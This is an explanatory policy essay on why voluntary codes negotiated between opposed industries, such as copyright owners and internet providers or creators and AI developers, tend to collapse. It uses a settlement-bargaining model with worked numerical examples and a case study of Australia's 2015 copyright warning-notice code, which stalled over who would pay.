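# Why negotiated codes between opposing industries collapse, and what follows

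## What a negotiated code is and who takes part

A negotiated code is rules of conduct that opposing industries or groups negotiate with each other, usually at a government's request. Governments have asked copyright owners and internet providers (companies that sell internet access, often also telephone companies) to agree on a response to illegal downloading. They have also asked news publishers and online platforms to agree on payment for news, and creators and AI developers to agree on the use of creative work in AI training. In each case, much of one side's gain is a loss to the other.

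The UK's attempt to negotiate a code on copyright and AI was typical. In June 2023 the government announced that its Intellectual Property Office had invited the technology, creative and research sectors to join a working group (*The government's code of practice on copyright and AI*, 2023). The group was meant to make licences for data mining easier to get while protecting the owners of creative work. Firms would adopt the code voluntarily, but the government said it could consider legislation if the sides failed to agree.

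### How a code differs from its neighbours

Self-regulation is the arrangement most similar to a negotiated code. *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), a paper from Australia's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), defines it as an industry writing, running and enforcing its own rules with no legal backing. A recent example is the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), which publishers, agents and producers can sign to pledge responsible use of generative AI. It required no concessions from AI developers. The Dumfries House Principles on AI are an example from the technology industry, since the only signatories LaCasse names in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* are technology companies.

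A law binds everyone within its scope, including those who opposed it, but governments sometimes let the affected parties negotiate the details. In American negotiated rulemaking, agency officials and affected parties sit on a committee and seek consensus on a text that can become a proposed rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006). These talks resemble those over a code, but they end in a government regulation.

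A private contract binds only its parties, so when a picture library licenses its images to one AI developer, a rival developer owes nothing under the deal. A negotiated code sets rules of conduct for a whole trade, and any firm in the trade can join, but it binds only those that do unless a statute provides otherwise. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, tells businesses that an industry-led code applies only to those who sign up, and that the commission will not enforce it.

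### The parties, present and absent

One side wants a practice changed, as when film studios want internet providers to act against subscribers who share films illegally. The other side is the firms that would have to make the change and bear the cost. The roles can overlap. The British brief on AI promised protection for rights holders (the people and companies that own copyright in works) and easier access to material for AI firms, so each side was both asking for a concession and being asked to make one.

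The convenor is the body that calls the parties together and runs the talks, such as a ministry, a regulator or a standards organisation. The U.S. Code's *Negotiated Rulemaking Procedure* uses the word more narrowly, for a person who impartially helps an agency judge whether a negotiation is feasible and appropriate. A ministry that convenes talks on a code is rarely so impartial, because it wants a result and has a large say in what happens if the talks fail.

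Each party has a fallback, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail. The American film studios' association told the Department of Commerce in 2013 that a company's willingness to commit depends largely on the legal consequences it foresees if it refuses (quoted by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford; Stanford CIS, 2018). A firm has a reason to stay if it expects heavy damages or a hostile statute, but it can leave the talks without losing anything if its present conduct is lawful and profitable.

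Many of the people affected by a negotiated code have no part in negotiating it. Internet subscribers are the standard example. Small creators are another, even when their own industry takes part, because a delegation for "rights holders" may mostly represent publishers and record labels. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports complaints from individual artists that licensing arrangements between major rights holders and AI companies exclude them from meaningful consultation and obscure the terms. The artists fear that they will have little control over their work and receive little pay for it.

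### From request to collapse

A government asks for a code, often after a review has recommended one, and sets a deadline. The deadline matters because every month of talks favours whichever side is content with the present practice. The convenor picks the participants, who draft a text in a working group. Firms then decide whether to sign. Signatories apply the rules, and a trade body, an ombudsman or a regulator may check that they comply.

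Collapse here covers three outcomes. The parties may produce no text, they may finish a text that the intended firms decline to sign, or firms may sign and then let the code lapse by withdrawing, not renewing it or ceasing to apply it. A code that firms follow but that achieves little has not collapsed. The term refers only to the agreement, since a binding rule may follow the failure of the talks.

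What happens after a code collapses depends on its legal form. When a purely voluntary code collapses, nothing follows automatically. A government may have requested the code and even helped to write it, which ACMA calls quasi-regulation, but no official can enforce it. The British code of 2023 was meant to be of this kind.

A registered code is an industry-drafted code that becomes enforceable once a regulator accepts it. Australian broadcasters work under such codes. A viewer complains to the broadcaster first, and ACMA takes up the complaint if the broadcaster does not resolve it.

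Codes can also have a statutory backstop, a rule or power already in law that takes over if the parties do not agree. ACMA describes two versions. In one, a statute requires an industry to have a code, and the government imposes one if none appears. In the other, the statute does not require a code but includes a reserve power to make one mandatory. Either is a stronger threat than a minister's warning, because the legislature has already voted. A firm that hears a warning has to guess whether the government will find the time, the votes and a settled policy to carry it out. The dispute that led ministers to ask for a code is a reason to doubt that it will.

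### Why governments like codes and critics do not

Governments most readily cite speed as their reason for using codes. The European Union's AI Act had a short timetable that did not suit formal standard-setting, so legislators added a code of practice, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Another reason is expertise. ACMA, drawing on work by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists the use of an industry's own knowledge among the advantages of codes, along with flexibility and potentially lower compliance costs.

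A code also lets a government put off choosing between two lobbies. In March 2026 the UK government, in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that creators and developers had reached no consensus, dropped the reform it had preferred, and proposed working with industry and experts to develop best practice on disclosing training data. In August it cited this work in its reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which had called for a statutory duty to disclose.

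Critics first dispute the claim that negotiated codes save time. Under Australia's online safety law, industry associations draft the codes. The *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025) recommended that the regulator "hold the pen" instead, partly because drafting was expected to take less time that way. This was a forecast that no measurements supported. The *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) supported the recommendation in principle.

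There is harder evidence on the related promise that people who negotiate a text will not litigate over it. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that 6 of the 12 negotiated rules adopted by the US Environmental Protection Agency ended in court challenges, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. The sample is small, and binding regulations give opponents more to attack than a voluntary code does, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that taking part in negotiations prevents later disputes.

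The more serious charge is capture, in which an industry repeatedly bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the EU's AI code. *Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?* (2024), by the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia, argues that industry drafting also lowers standards, because providers will not sign a code that the least capable of them cannot meet. Its main example is the Australian social media code, which makes new accounts private by default for users under 16, while the British and Irish regimes do so for users under 18.

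The example is better evidence of capture than of levelling down. Reset.Tech Australia points out that many of the companies behind the Australian draft already offered young people stronger protection overseas, so inability cannot explain the draft's weaker protection. One industry also wrote the code, and public-interest groups were only consulted. Two industries with opposed interests might check each other better, although they could still agree at the expense of people who aren't part of the negotiation.

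That last possibility is the main complaint about leaving parties out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made it in *Shadow Regulation*, a 2016 essay on private agreements to police the internet. Users can lobby against a bill or boycott a company, but they often do not know that an industry agreement exists, and boycotting one firm does little when the agreement covers several. EFF thinks officials are unlikely to help because they see such deals as "a cheap and easy alternative to regulation".

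ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, replied within weeks in *EFF Throws and Provides Shade* (2016), defending the agreements as reasonable, good-faith solutions that lawmakers and independent experts had welcomed. EFF accepts that voluntary agreements can be a good way to avoid heavy-handed regulation if the process is inclusive, balanced and accountable, so the dispute is over how often the process meets those conditions. A formal chance to comment may not be enough to meet them, since Reset.Tech Australia relays accounts of a drafting process that exhausted the public-interest representatives who took part.

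### The copyright law behind the disputes

Most of the best-documented negotiations concern copyright, where what a party can fall back on if talks fail depends on a few legal rules. Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever acquires the author's rights, exclusive rights over it. In Britain, these include the rights to copy the work, distribute copies, perform it in public and put it online, according to the UK government's 2026 report. Anyone else normally needs permission, usually a licence, and infringes the copyright by going ahead without it. Copyright protects the expression in a work but not the facts, so a journalist may report a rival's discovery in new words. Several people can own rights in one item, so a pop song may have different owners for the tune, the lyrics and the recording.

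Copyright exceptions permit some uses without a licence, such as quotation and news reporting. International treaties limit them to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harm its owner. The United States also has fair use, an open-ended defence that courts decide case by case. They consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original.

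AI developers depend on the rules for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, including to train AI models. British law's exception covers only non-commercial research, while Singapore's also covers commercial use. The EU has one exception for scientific research and a general one with an opt-out, which allows a use unless the owner objects in a recognised way. For works online, the objection has to be machine-readable.

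The EU's Court of Justice is considering how far the general exception covers AI training. In November 2026 Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the court, gave a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but analysed them anyway. American developers rely on fair use, which is no more settled. By March 2026 rights holders had reportedly brought over 70 copyright cases concerning AI in US courts.

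Copyright is also territorial, so the law that applies is that of the country where the copying takes place. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States. A rights holder negotiating in London may therefore be seeking payment for copying that British law does not cover.

Internet providers are in a different position because their customers do the copying. A provider is liable for it only under secondary liability, the rules that make one party responsible for another's infringement. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). In 1998 Congress created "safe harbours" that protect providers from this liability if they have a policy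 of cutting off repeat infringers and, for some services, run a notice-and-takedown system. Under that system, a copyright owner reports infringing material and asks the service to remove it.

The US Supreme Court weakened the legal threat to internet providers in March 2026. A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion against the provider Cox, which kept serving subscribers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. The justices held unanimously that Cox was not liable, and seven of them confined liability for customers' infringement to companies that induce it or offer a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, warned that providers now have little reason to keep meeting the safe-harbour conditions. An American provider that a film studio invites to negotiate is now in a much better position if the talks fail. The ruling does much less for an AI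 developer accused of copying works to train a model, because the developer made the copies itself.

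## When two sides will sign: the bargaining conditions

Economists have a standard method for estimating how much a party will concede in talks, such as those between film studios and an American internet provider after the Cox ruling. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed it in the early 1970s to explain why people settle most legal disputes and take the rest to trial.

Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, modelled plea bargaining and reasoned that a prosecutor and a defendant strike a deal only if it leaves each better off than they expect to be at trial. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, set out the same condition for civil suits, which go to court when the least the plaintiff will accept exceeds the most the defendant will pay. The same reasoning applies to a negotiated code if the two sides would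 otherwise fight over a court ruling or a statute.

### The settlement inequality

If rights holders (R) and AI developers (D) fail to agree on a code, R will press for an imposed rule that would transfer value L from D to R. R estimates the chance of that rule as p_R and D estimates it as p_D, and the two estimates may differ. The fight would cost them c_R and c_D respectively. D also continues its present practice while the fight lasts, which is worth V to D. The simplest version of this model assumes that R loses nothing from the delay beyond c_R, that the rule takes from D exactly what it gives to R, and that both sides care only about the average outcome, not the risk.

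If R refuses to sign, it expects to gain p_R·L and to spend c_R. It will therefore accept a payment t only if

t ≥ p_R·L − c_R

If D refuses, it expects to lose p_D·L and to spend c_D, but it gains V from the delay. The most it will pay is

t ≤ p_D·L + c_D − V

A payment that satisfies both conditions exists only if R's minimum is no higher than D's maximum. Rearranging gives

(p_R − p_D)·L ≤ c_R + c_D − V

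The left side is the parties' disagreement about the law, expressed in money. The right side is what they jointly save by not fighting, less what D would gain by stalling. A code may oblige D to disclose its sources or honour opt-outs instead of paying cash, and t is then the value of those concessions. Posner also subtracted the cost of negotiating, which can be large for a code because working groups may meet for months. The numbers below leave it out.

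The table applies the inequality to four invented cases. In all of them L is 100 and each side would spend 10 on the fight.

| Case | p_R | p_D | V | R accepts at least | D pays at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar estimates | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Deal between 30 and 40 |
| Rival optimism | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 60 | 30 | No deal |
| Similar estimates, valuable delay | 0.4 | 0.3 | 15 | 30 | 25 | No deal |
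| Faint threat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −5 | 15 | Deal between −5 and 15 |

When a range of deals is possible, the two sides still have to agree on a price. Landes concluded that the terms within the range depend on the parties' relative bargaining strength. Posner assumed that talks rarely fail merely because the parties cannot agree on a price. That assumption is less safe for codes. For example, Australian copyright owners and internet providers later agreed on the text of a warning scheme but not on who would pay for it.

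The best evidence on how such ranges work comes from medical malpractice. *Settlement Out of Court* (Danzon and Lillard, 1983) analysed 5,832 claims from American insurers' files. Patients dropped 43% of the claims without payment, the parties settled 51%, and about 7% went to a verdict. Danzon and Lillard estimated that settlements averaged 74% of what the patient would have received by winning in court, and that they were much closer to the most the defendant would pay than to the least the patient would accept. Nobody observes either of those limits, so Danzon and Lillard could not test their model directly, and the estimates depend on its assumptions.

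When litigation costs less, the two sides have less room for a deal. Landes found that more defendants in US federal courts went to trial where the government subsidised more of their legal fees. Danzon and Lillard estimated that cutting both sides' cost of taking a malpractice claim to a verdict by 30% would lower total litigation costs by only 3%, because more cases would go to a verdict and patients would drop fewer. A fund for copyright test cases could therefore help rights holders in court but make a code less likely.

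### Why rival optimism blocks a deal

In the rival-optimism case, the disagreement about the law is worth 50, but the two sides would save only 20 by avoiding a fight. Posner called "mutual optimism" a principal cause of litigation. The British talks on copyright and AI were vulnerable to this optimism because the two sides disputed what existing law already required.

Higher stakes make the same disagreement more likely to block a deal. With estimates of 0.4 and 0.3 and a cost of fighting of 10 each, the parties can agree if L is 200 or less. If L is 300, R wants at least 110 and D will pay at most 100. Litigation budgets usually grow with the stakes, which reduces the effect, but a growing market for AI can still make a code harder to reach even if nobody changes their view of the law.

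Better information should bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Posner imagined a set of cases worth 1,000 each, in which the plaintiff's true chance of winning was one half and the parties' guesses scattered around it. When the guesses scattered less widely, the share of cases that settled rose from 69% to 80%. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2019) models parties who expect public information about their case to arrive before trial. They settle when it arrives, if not earlier. A court ruling on similar facts could have this effect on talks over a code. It may also reduce what one side can get from a deal, as the Cox ruling probably did for American film studios.

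Talks can fail because of optimism or because one side knows something the other does not. Seabury and Talley (2003) treated these as rival explanations in *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms*. AI developers know which works they copied, and rights holders often have to guess. Posner explained that a party might withhold a damaging fact because, if it shares the fact and the talks still fail, it can no longer surprise its opponent at trial. Courts can compel disclosure, but a ministry running a voluntary working group usually cannot. Disclosure would not always help, since rights holders may raise their demands if they learn that developers copied more than expected.

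Danzon and Lillard's model also implies that disputes reaching a verdict are atypical, because the parties misjudged the outcome by more than the cost of a trial. Collapsed codes probably also overrepresent disputes in which the law was unclear.

### Delay and faint threats

When delay is valuable to D, the two sides no longer reach a deal, even though the law, costs and estimates are the same as in the first case. D's maximum falls from 40 to 25 because D gains 15 while the fight continues.

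Posner reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lawsuits. Court delay makes a future judgment worth less today to both parties, which reduces the stakes and makes settlement more likely. Many plaintiffs are also more impatient for money than the insurers they sue, so the least they will accept falls faster than the most the insurer will pay. But Posner was mainly discussing compensation for past accidents, whereas a code governs ongoing conduct. Unless the eventual rule applies retroactively to the waiting period, D keeps what it earned in the meantime.

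The result also depends on delay costing R nothing extra. Suppose delay costs R 15 as well, perhaps because illustrators lose commissions to AI images during the talks. R's minimum then falls to 15 while D's maximum stays at 25, so the parties can again agree. The range is as wide as it was without delay but 15 lower. Delay therefore narrows the range only to the extent that D gains more from it than R loses, and otherwise it lowers the price. A government can offset the effect by imposing interim duties or by backdating the rule to the start of the talks.

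In the faint-threat case the parties agree about the law, so nothing prevents a deal, but even R's best deal gives it only 15% of what the rule would. The range's lower end is negative because R would concede up to 5 to avoid spending 10 on a fight that it expects to bring in 5. In practice R would more likely give up. Danzon and Lillard added the option of giving up to their model to explain why patients abandoned so many claims. Once D expects R to give up, D has little reason to pay anything. A faint threat is therefore likely to produce a code that records what the developers already do, or adds a little to keep good relations.

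Governments may turn to codes when their threats to regulate are weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) studies schemes in which a government offers polluters modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated such schemes as an inexpensive way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when opponents have made an environmental tax politically impossible. If Lyon is right, a firm invited to negotiate a code can take the invitation as some evidence that ministers lack the votes for a law.

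### Research on bargaining under a legal threat

The classic account of how law affects private bargaining concerns divorce. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) cited estimates that fewer than 10% of divorcing American couples contest a dispute in court. They argued that the law mainly gives each spouse "bargaining chips", meaning the outcome a court would impose if the couple failed to agree. A mother who could count on a court to give her custody, for example, would accept less time with the children only in exchange for something she valued more.

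Mnookin and Kornhauser illustrated the point with a couple dividing shares worth $10,000, where a trial would cost each spouse $1,000. If a court would certainly split the shares equally, each spouse would end up with $4,000 after a trial, so neither would accept less than that in a settlement. The example matches the settlement inequality, but they also considered the parties' preferences, their attitudes to risk and the scope for bluffing. Different preferences help, because each side can give up what it values less. For instance, rights holders may care a great deal about a list of training sources that costs a developer little to produce.

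They also explained why some couples still end up in court. A spouse may want to punish the other, both may bluff too far, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. Codes can run into the last problem, because it is difficult to compromise between a rule that requires permission in advance and one that allows copying until the owner objects. Organisations face a further obstacle, which is precedent. Divorcing spouses rarely care about setting one, but record companies and AI developers expect many more disputes and may fight a small case to win a useful ruling.

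Mnookin and Kornhauser said that their account was not a complete theory and that no theory of bargaining could confidently predict outcomes. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, treated how much the law influences negotiations as an open question. It hypothesized that the influence depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers are involved and whom they ask for information. A trade association with its own lawyers is probably better informed than a divorcing spouse, though small creators may not be.

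Economists have applied similar reasoning to pollution. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who may reach a voluntary agreement because the polluter fears legislation. They assumed that an agreement can cost less than a law, partly because the firm can choose how to comply. Their *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) considered whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment.

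In an invented example, a firm thinks there is a 20% chance of a law that would cost it 100, so it will accept voluntary duties costing up to 20. If cutting pollution voluntarily costs half as much as complying with the law, duties costing 20 would achieve 40% of the reduction the law would require. That is twice the average reduction the public can expect from waiting for the law, but less than half of what the law would achieve if it passed.

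Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, found that such agreements could raise compliance costs and leave society worse off. The settlement inequality helps explain this risk because it includes only the negotiating parties' gains, not the costs to outsiders such as internet subscribers.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined self-regulation by European industry. "Hierarchy" is the state's power to impose a rule, which remains in the background while an industry regulates itself. They observed that politicians increasingly rely on private actors in technically complex fields for their greater expertise. This reliance can weaken the threat of legislation, because a legislature that needs an industry's help to write a code may also struggle to write a good law without it.

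Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) gives the fullest theory of such threats. It defines them as threats by legislators to enact an unwelcome law unless firms or other organisations change their conduct, with an implied promise to drop the law if they do. Halfteck supported the theory with a game-theory model and ten case studies from different areas of American policy. In the model, a threat changes behaviour if its targets find it credible and think the law is likely enough to pass. Legislators can make a threat credible by committing themselves in advance, having a reputation for following through, or being visibly angry enough to act.

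Halfteck's two conditions help explain what goes into D's estimate, p_D. If developers see an even chance of a minister introducing a bill, and a 40% chance of that bill passing, p_D is 0.2. With the numbers used above, they would pay at most 30. Rights holders who are sure the minister will act, and agree about the bill's prospects, would put the overall chance at 0.4 and demand at least 30. If the developers were slightly more doubtful, the talks would end, even though both sides agree about copyright law.

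### Coalitions, reputation and legitimacy

The model treats each side as a single actor, but each is a coalition. Suppose publishers and individual artists each hold half the rights and would each bear half of R's costs. The publishers put the chance of a rule at 0.4 and will accept 15 for their share, while the artists put it at 0.7 and want 30. Together they demand 45, but the developers, who put it at 0.3, will pay only 40. The developers could still reach a deal with the publishers alone for between 15 and 20, which would leave the artists outside the code.

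Coalition members may also withhold consent to claim a larger share. Posner noted that this incentive is strong in disputes with many parties, but set the problem aside because most lawsuits have only two. Codes usually have more, and where the rules require consensus, any one party can block agreement. Leaders may also have their own interests. Landes allowed for prosecutors who want the publicity of a trial, and the head of a trade body may similarly gain more from a public fight than from a modest settlement.

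The main danger on the developers' side is free-riding, in which a firm stays out of the code and lets others pay to avert the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that will face an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target. They found that some firms still have an incentive to take part.

Suppose ten firms will each pay a tax of 10 unless the industry meets a target voluntarily, which would cost 45 in total, shared equally by the firms that take part. If five take part, each pays 9. If one of them left, the other four would each have to pay 11.25, more than the tax, so they would give up and all ten firms would be taxed. Each of the five therefore does better by staying, even though the other five pay nothing. A code that only some AI developers sign can survive in the same way, but only if the threatened law would cover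 the whole industry and the signatories can avert it on their own.

Another objection is that firms may sign for their reputation, even with no law in prospect. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist selling to consumers. In a single round the firm can end up selling products of low environmental quality, but over several rounds it may improve them to build a reputation, depending on what consumers know. In the settlement inequality, reputation is an extra cost of refusing, which raises D's maximum. In the valuable-delay case, a reputational benefit of 8 from signing would raise the maximum from 25 to 33 and make a deal possible again. The condition about consumers' knowledge is hard to meet in AI, since few customers can tell what material a developer used to train its model, and most of them are not the people whose work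 it copied.

The last objection is that governments should not bargain this way even if it works. Halfteck accepted that threats can be efficient in the short term but argued that they let legislators escape the usual checks on their power. A legislator can change an industry's conduct without winning a majority, risking a presidential veto, or exposing a statute to judicial review. Halfteck concluded that the long-run damage to democracy and the economy outweighs the benefits, and that the best domain for legislative threats is "an empty set". Ten case studies are weak evidence for such a broad claim about long-run harm. The constitutional argument is strongest in the United States, because a British government with a secure majority could usually pass the law it threatens.

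Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposed a narrower test for contractual duress, blackmail and the conditions that governments attach to benefits. A threat of lawful action is improperly coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have taken the action if they had been unable to threaten it. Under this test, a minister who would legislate anyway could offer an industry the chance to act first, but threatening a harsh bill only to extract concessions would be improper. Sincere threats also tend to be more credible, although a legislator might carry out a contrived threat just to protect a reputation for toughness.

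Elhauge's test does not resolve Halfteck's complaint about skipping the vote. Halfteck instead prefers legislation that takes effect after a delay and lapses under set conditions. A statutory backstop also puts the vote before the bargaining, but the legislature must first agree on what will happen if the talks fail.

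## Copyright warning notices: agreement on the text, none on the cost

In December 2014, when Australian law already provided a backstop, the government told copyright owners and internet providers to write a code. Within four months the two sides had agreed on the text of a scheme to warn subscribers who shared films and music illegally. They never agreed on who would pay for it, and no subscriber received a warning.

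The two sides had disagreed over money before. Film companies sued iiNet, an Australian internet provider, over its customers' downloading and lost in 2012. That same year, more than twelve months of talks on a warning scheme collapsed. According to *CA response to Online Copyright Infringement Consultation Paper* (2014), a submission by the providers' trade body, the Communications Alliance, the parties had settled the main elements of a trial but could not agree on how to fund it.

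### The ministers' ultimatum

In 2014 the government proposed amending the Copyright Act, but withdrew the proposals after both sides criticised them. Instead, on 10 December, the Attorney-General, George Brandis, and the communications minister, Malcolm Turnbull, wrote to industry leaders. They wanted an industry code by 8 April 2015 that included a process for telling consumers about a copyright breach and pointing them to lawful content.

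The government would impose binding arrangements if the parties missed the date, according to the official answer in the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Question No. SBE14/064*. Without a new statute, Brandis could prescribe a code under the Copyright Act, or Turnbull could direct the regulator, ACMA, to write an industry standard under the Telecommunications Act.

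The threat was less definite than it looked. The government would decide the timing only after the negotiations, and the Telecommunications Act set no deadline for ACMA to write a standard. A government official told senators that ministers "may consider other options" if the industries failed to agree.

Ministers gave even less guidance on costs. They wanted the two sides to share them fairly, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia (2015), a group representing internet users, but each side could believe its own proposal was fair. The Communications Alliance had already complained that the government seemed reluctant to say whether rights holders should reimburse providers' reasonable costs.

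### What code C653 required

A working committee of mainly telecommunications companies, including the three largest providers, wrote the first draft. Music, film and television bodies contributed, as did two groups representing consumers and internet users. After more than 370 public submissions, the Communications Alliance lodged the final text with ACMA as code C653:2015 on the day of the deadline.

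The procedure began when a rights holder detected a suspected infringement on a peer-to-peer network, where users' computers send files directly to one another. The rights holder recorded the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and reported it to the provider. Wiseman, Vitins and Murphy, lawyers at the firm Allens, described what followed in the draft:

1. The provider matched the address to a customer's account and emailed an "education notice".
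2. If a second report arrived more than 14 days but less than 12 months later, the provider sent a "warning notice".
3. If a third arrived more than 14 days after the warning and within 12 months of the first notice, the provider sent a "final notice" and asked the customer to acknowledge it.
4. The customer then had 28 days to challenge any of the three notices before an adjudication panel.
5. Unless the challenge succeeded, the provider kept the address on a list for 24 months, and rights holders could ask to see the list.

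A rights holder could use the list to apply for preliminary discovery, a court order that reveals whom to sue. Providers had to help with the application, but they would not give out a name without an order and did not have to slow or cut off anyone's connection.

The code applied to providers with at least 1,000 residential fixed-line customers, about 70 companies. It left out mobile and wireless services and the business plans that made up more than a fifth of Australian internet subscriptions. Together, the providers would send up to 200,000 notices a year, and rights holders could negotiate to pay for more. To take part, rights holders had to help fund the scheme, submit their detection methods to an independent audit and indemnify the providers.

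Under this text, rights holders gained providers' cooperation in court, and providers could cite their compliance as evidence that they had not authorised their customers' infringement. Two court cases had reduced the value of both concessions. iiNet had already defeated the film companies without any code, and the day before the code was lodged, news broke that a court had allowed the makers of *Dallas Buyers Club* to obtain the names of subscribers linked to illegal copies. Wiseman and Murphy still expected rights holders to prefer the scheme, because providers had opposed the *Dallas Buyers Club* application and would not oppose one made under the code.

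Consumers won some changes during the consultation. The committee dropped a A$25 fee for challenging a notice, and rights holders took on the cost of challenges, at least initially. The committee also added a second consumer seat to the body that would run the scheme, though the two industries kept control of the chair and would choose which organisation filled the new seat.

### The missing price

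The code that reached ACMA contained almost nothing on cost, requiring only that the funding arrangements not unduly burden smaller providers. The Communications Alliance's chief executive, John Stanton, said in its announcement, *Industry Code to Help Combat Internet Piracy Lodged for Registration* (2015), that "some commercial details" were still unsettled, including parts of the funding.

The parties left those details to a separate commercial agreement. This allowed them to meet the ministers' deadline, and it probably also weakened the government's threat to step in if they had not agreed by 8 April. The government received an agreed text that day and then had to decide whether a code without a budget counted as a failure. ACMA told a Senate hearing that registration had stalled. Without registration, it could not direct providers to comply, and they faced no penalties.

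The Communications Alliance thought rights holders should cover most of the scheme's cost because they would enjoy an "enormous financial upside" if people stopped infringing. The rights holders wanted each side to bear its own costs, with rights holders paying to detect infringement and providers paying to send notices. Richard Freudenstein, the chief executive of the pay-television company Foxtel, predicted that "recalcitrant ISPs" would otherwise make the scheme expensive, slow and difficult, as iTnews reported in *Foxtel urges government to force the hand of ISPs*.

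Both arguments have some force. Providers have little reason to process notices cheaply if someone else pays, and rights holders have little reason to limit the notices they send if each one costs them nothing. Sharing the processing cost would give both a reason to economise, but they could not agree on what that cost was.

By mid-2015 the providers' tentative figure was more than A$30 for each IP address, which rights holders disputed. The two sides jointly hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to estimate what providers would have to spend. iTnews' *ISPs blindsided by 'shelved' Australian piracy code* reported that the firm found the cost would be closer to the providers' estimate of A$27 than to the rights holders' A$6. The table multiplies the figures by the cap of 200,000 notices, assuming each notice meant processing one address.

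| Estimate | Cost per address or notice | Cost of 200,000 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | A$6 | A$1.2 million |
| Village Roadshow, a film company, in 2016 | A$16 to A$20 | A$3.2 million to A$4 million |
| Providers, at the time of the audit | A$27 | A$5.4 million |
| Providers, mid-2015 | More than A$30 | More than A$6 million |

The gap between A$6 and A$27 comes to A$4.2 million a year, which is not much for two national industries to divide. They had also settled five of the six cost issues, leaving only the cost of processing notices, which included preparing them, contacting customers and answering calls from angry ones. The providers probably cared more about the principle than the first year's bill. By paying to process notices, they would accept some responsibility for policing their customers, and rights holders could later ask for a higher cap.

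The cap also made automation hard to justify. Stanton said providers could largely automate the work, but at a cost in the "multiple millions". If automation cost A$4 million, for example, it would add A$20 to each of the first year's 200,000 notices. The cost per notice would fall if rights holders sent many more, but that would require the larger commitment that providers were resisting.

The audit seems to have ended the talks by persuading the rights holders that the scheme cost more than it was worth to them, though better information normally helps parties settle. Graham Burke, co-chief executive of Village Roadshow, complained that at A$16 to A$20 a notice, "You might as well give people a DVD".

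### From stall to suspension

The scheme missed its planned start on 1 September 2015. That month Turnbull became prime minister and responsibility for copyright passed from Brandis to a new communications minister, Mitch Fifield. Crikey described Fifield's approach as much softer and reported that the move had worried rights holders. Stanton told Computerworld that the two sides exchanged commercial proposals late in 2015 but held no substantive talks in early 2016 (*Copyright notice scheme takes back seat to website blocking*, 2016).

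In February 2016 Burke told a journalist that the rights holders had decided not to go ahead. Burke said the audit had shown the scheme to be too much of a burden on providers and too expensive for the rights holders. Stanton replied that the providers had received no formal notice of a withdrawal.

The formal end came in a joint letter from the Communications Alliance and Foxtel to ACMA, dated 28 April 2016 and reported in May. Reid (2016), in *Aus’ three-strikes piracy scheme wasn’t ’ditched’*, quoted their explanation that the parties had agreed on the text of the code but not on "how to apportion all of the costs". The signatories denied that anyone had lacked good faith and planned to review the position in April 2017. ACMA never registered the code, and the government never imposed one of its own.

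### The blocking law

The letter's second reason for the suspension was that attention had shifted to blocking websites. The ministers had announced a blocking law on the same day they demanded a code, and Parliament passed the law in June 2015, while the parties were still arguing over costs. The new section 115A of the Copyright Act lets a rights holder ask the Federal Court to order providers to block an overseas website that facilitates infringement.

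The law gave rights holders a better fallback. They no longer needed the providers' consent to act, and a single order could block a site for all of a provider's customers. Blocking did not identify individual infringers and did not apply to sites hosted in Australia, but rights holders now had less reason to pay for warnings. In the settlement inequality, the law raised the minimum they would accept from a deal.

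In 2014 the Communications Alliance warned that changing copyright law before the two sides had agreed on a scheme would "remove any incentive" to agree. It was commenting on proposals that the government later withdrew, but the argument applies just as well to section 115A. A convenor that wants a code can make a new remedy conditional on the talks failing, but the Australian government offered the remedy whether or not they succeeded.

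The blocking law better explains why rights holders made so little effort to restart the talks than why the talks failed. The 2012 talks had failed over funding when no such law was in prospect, and the 2015 talks stalled on the same issue.

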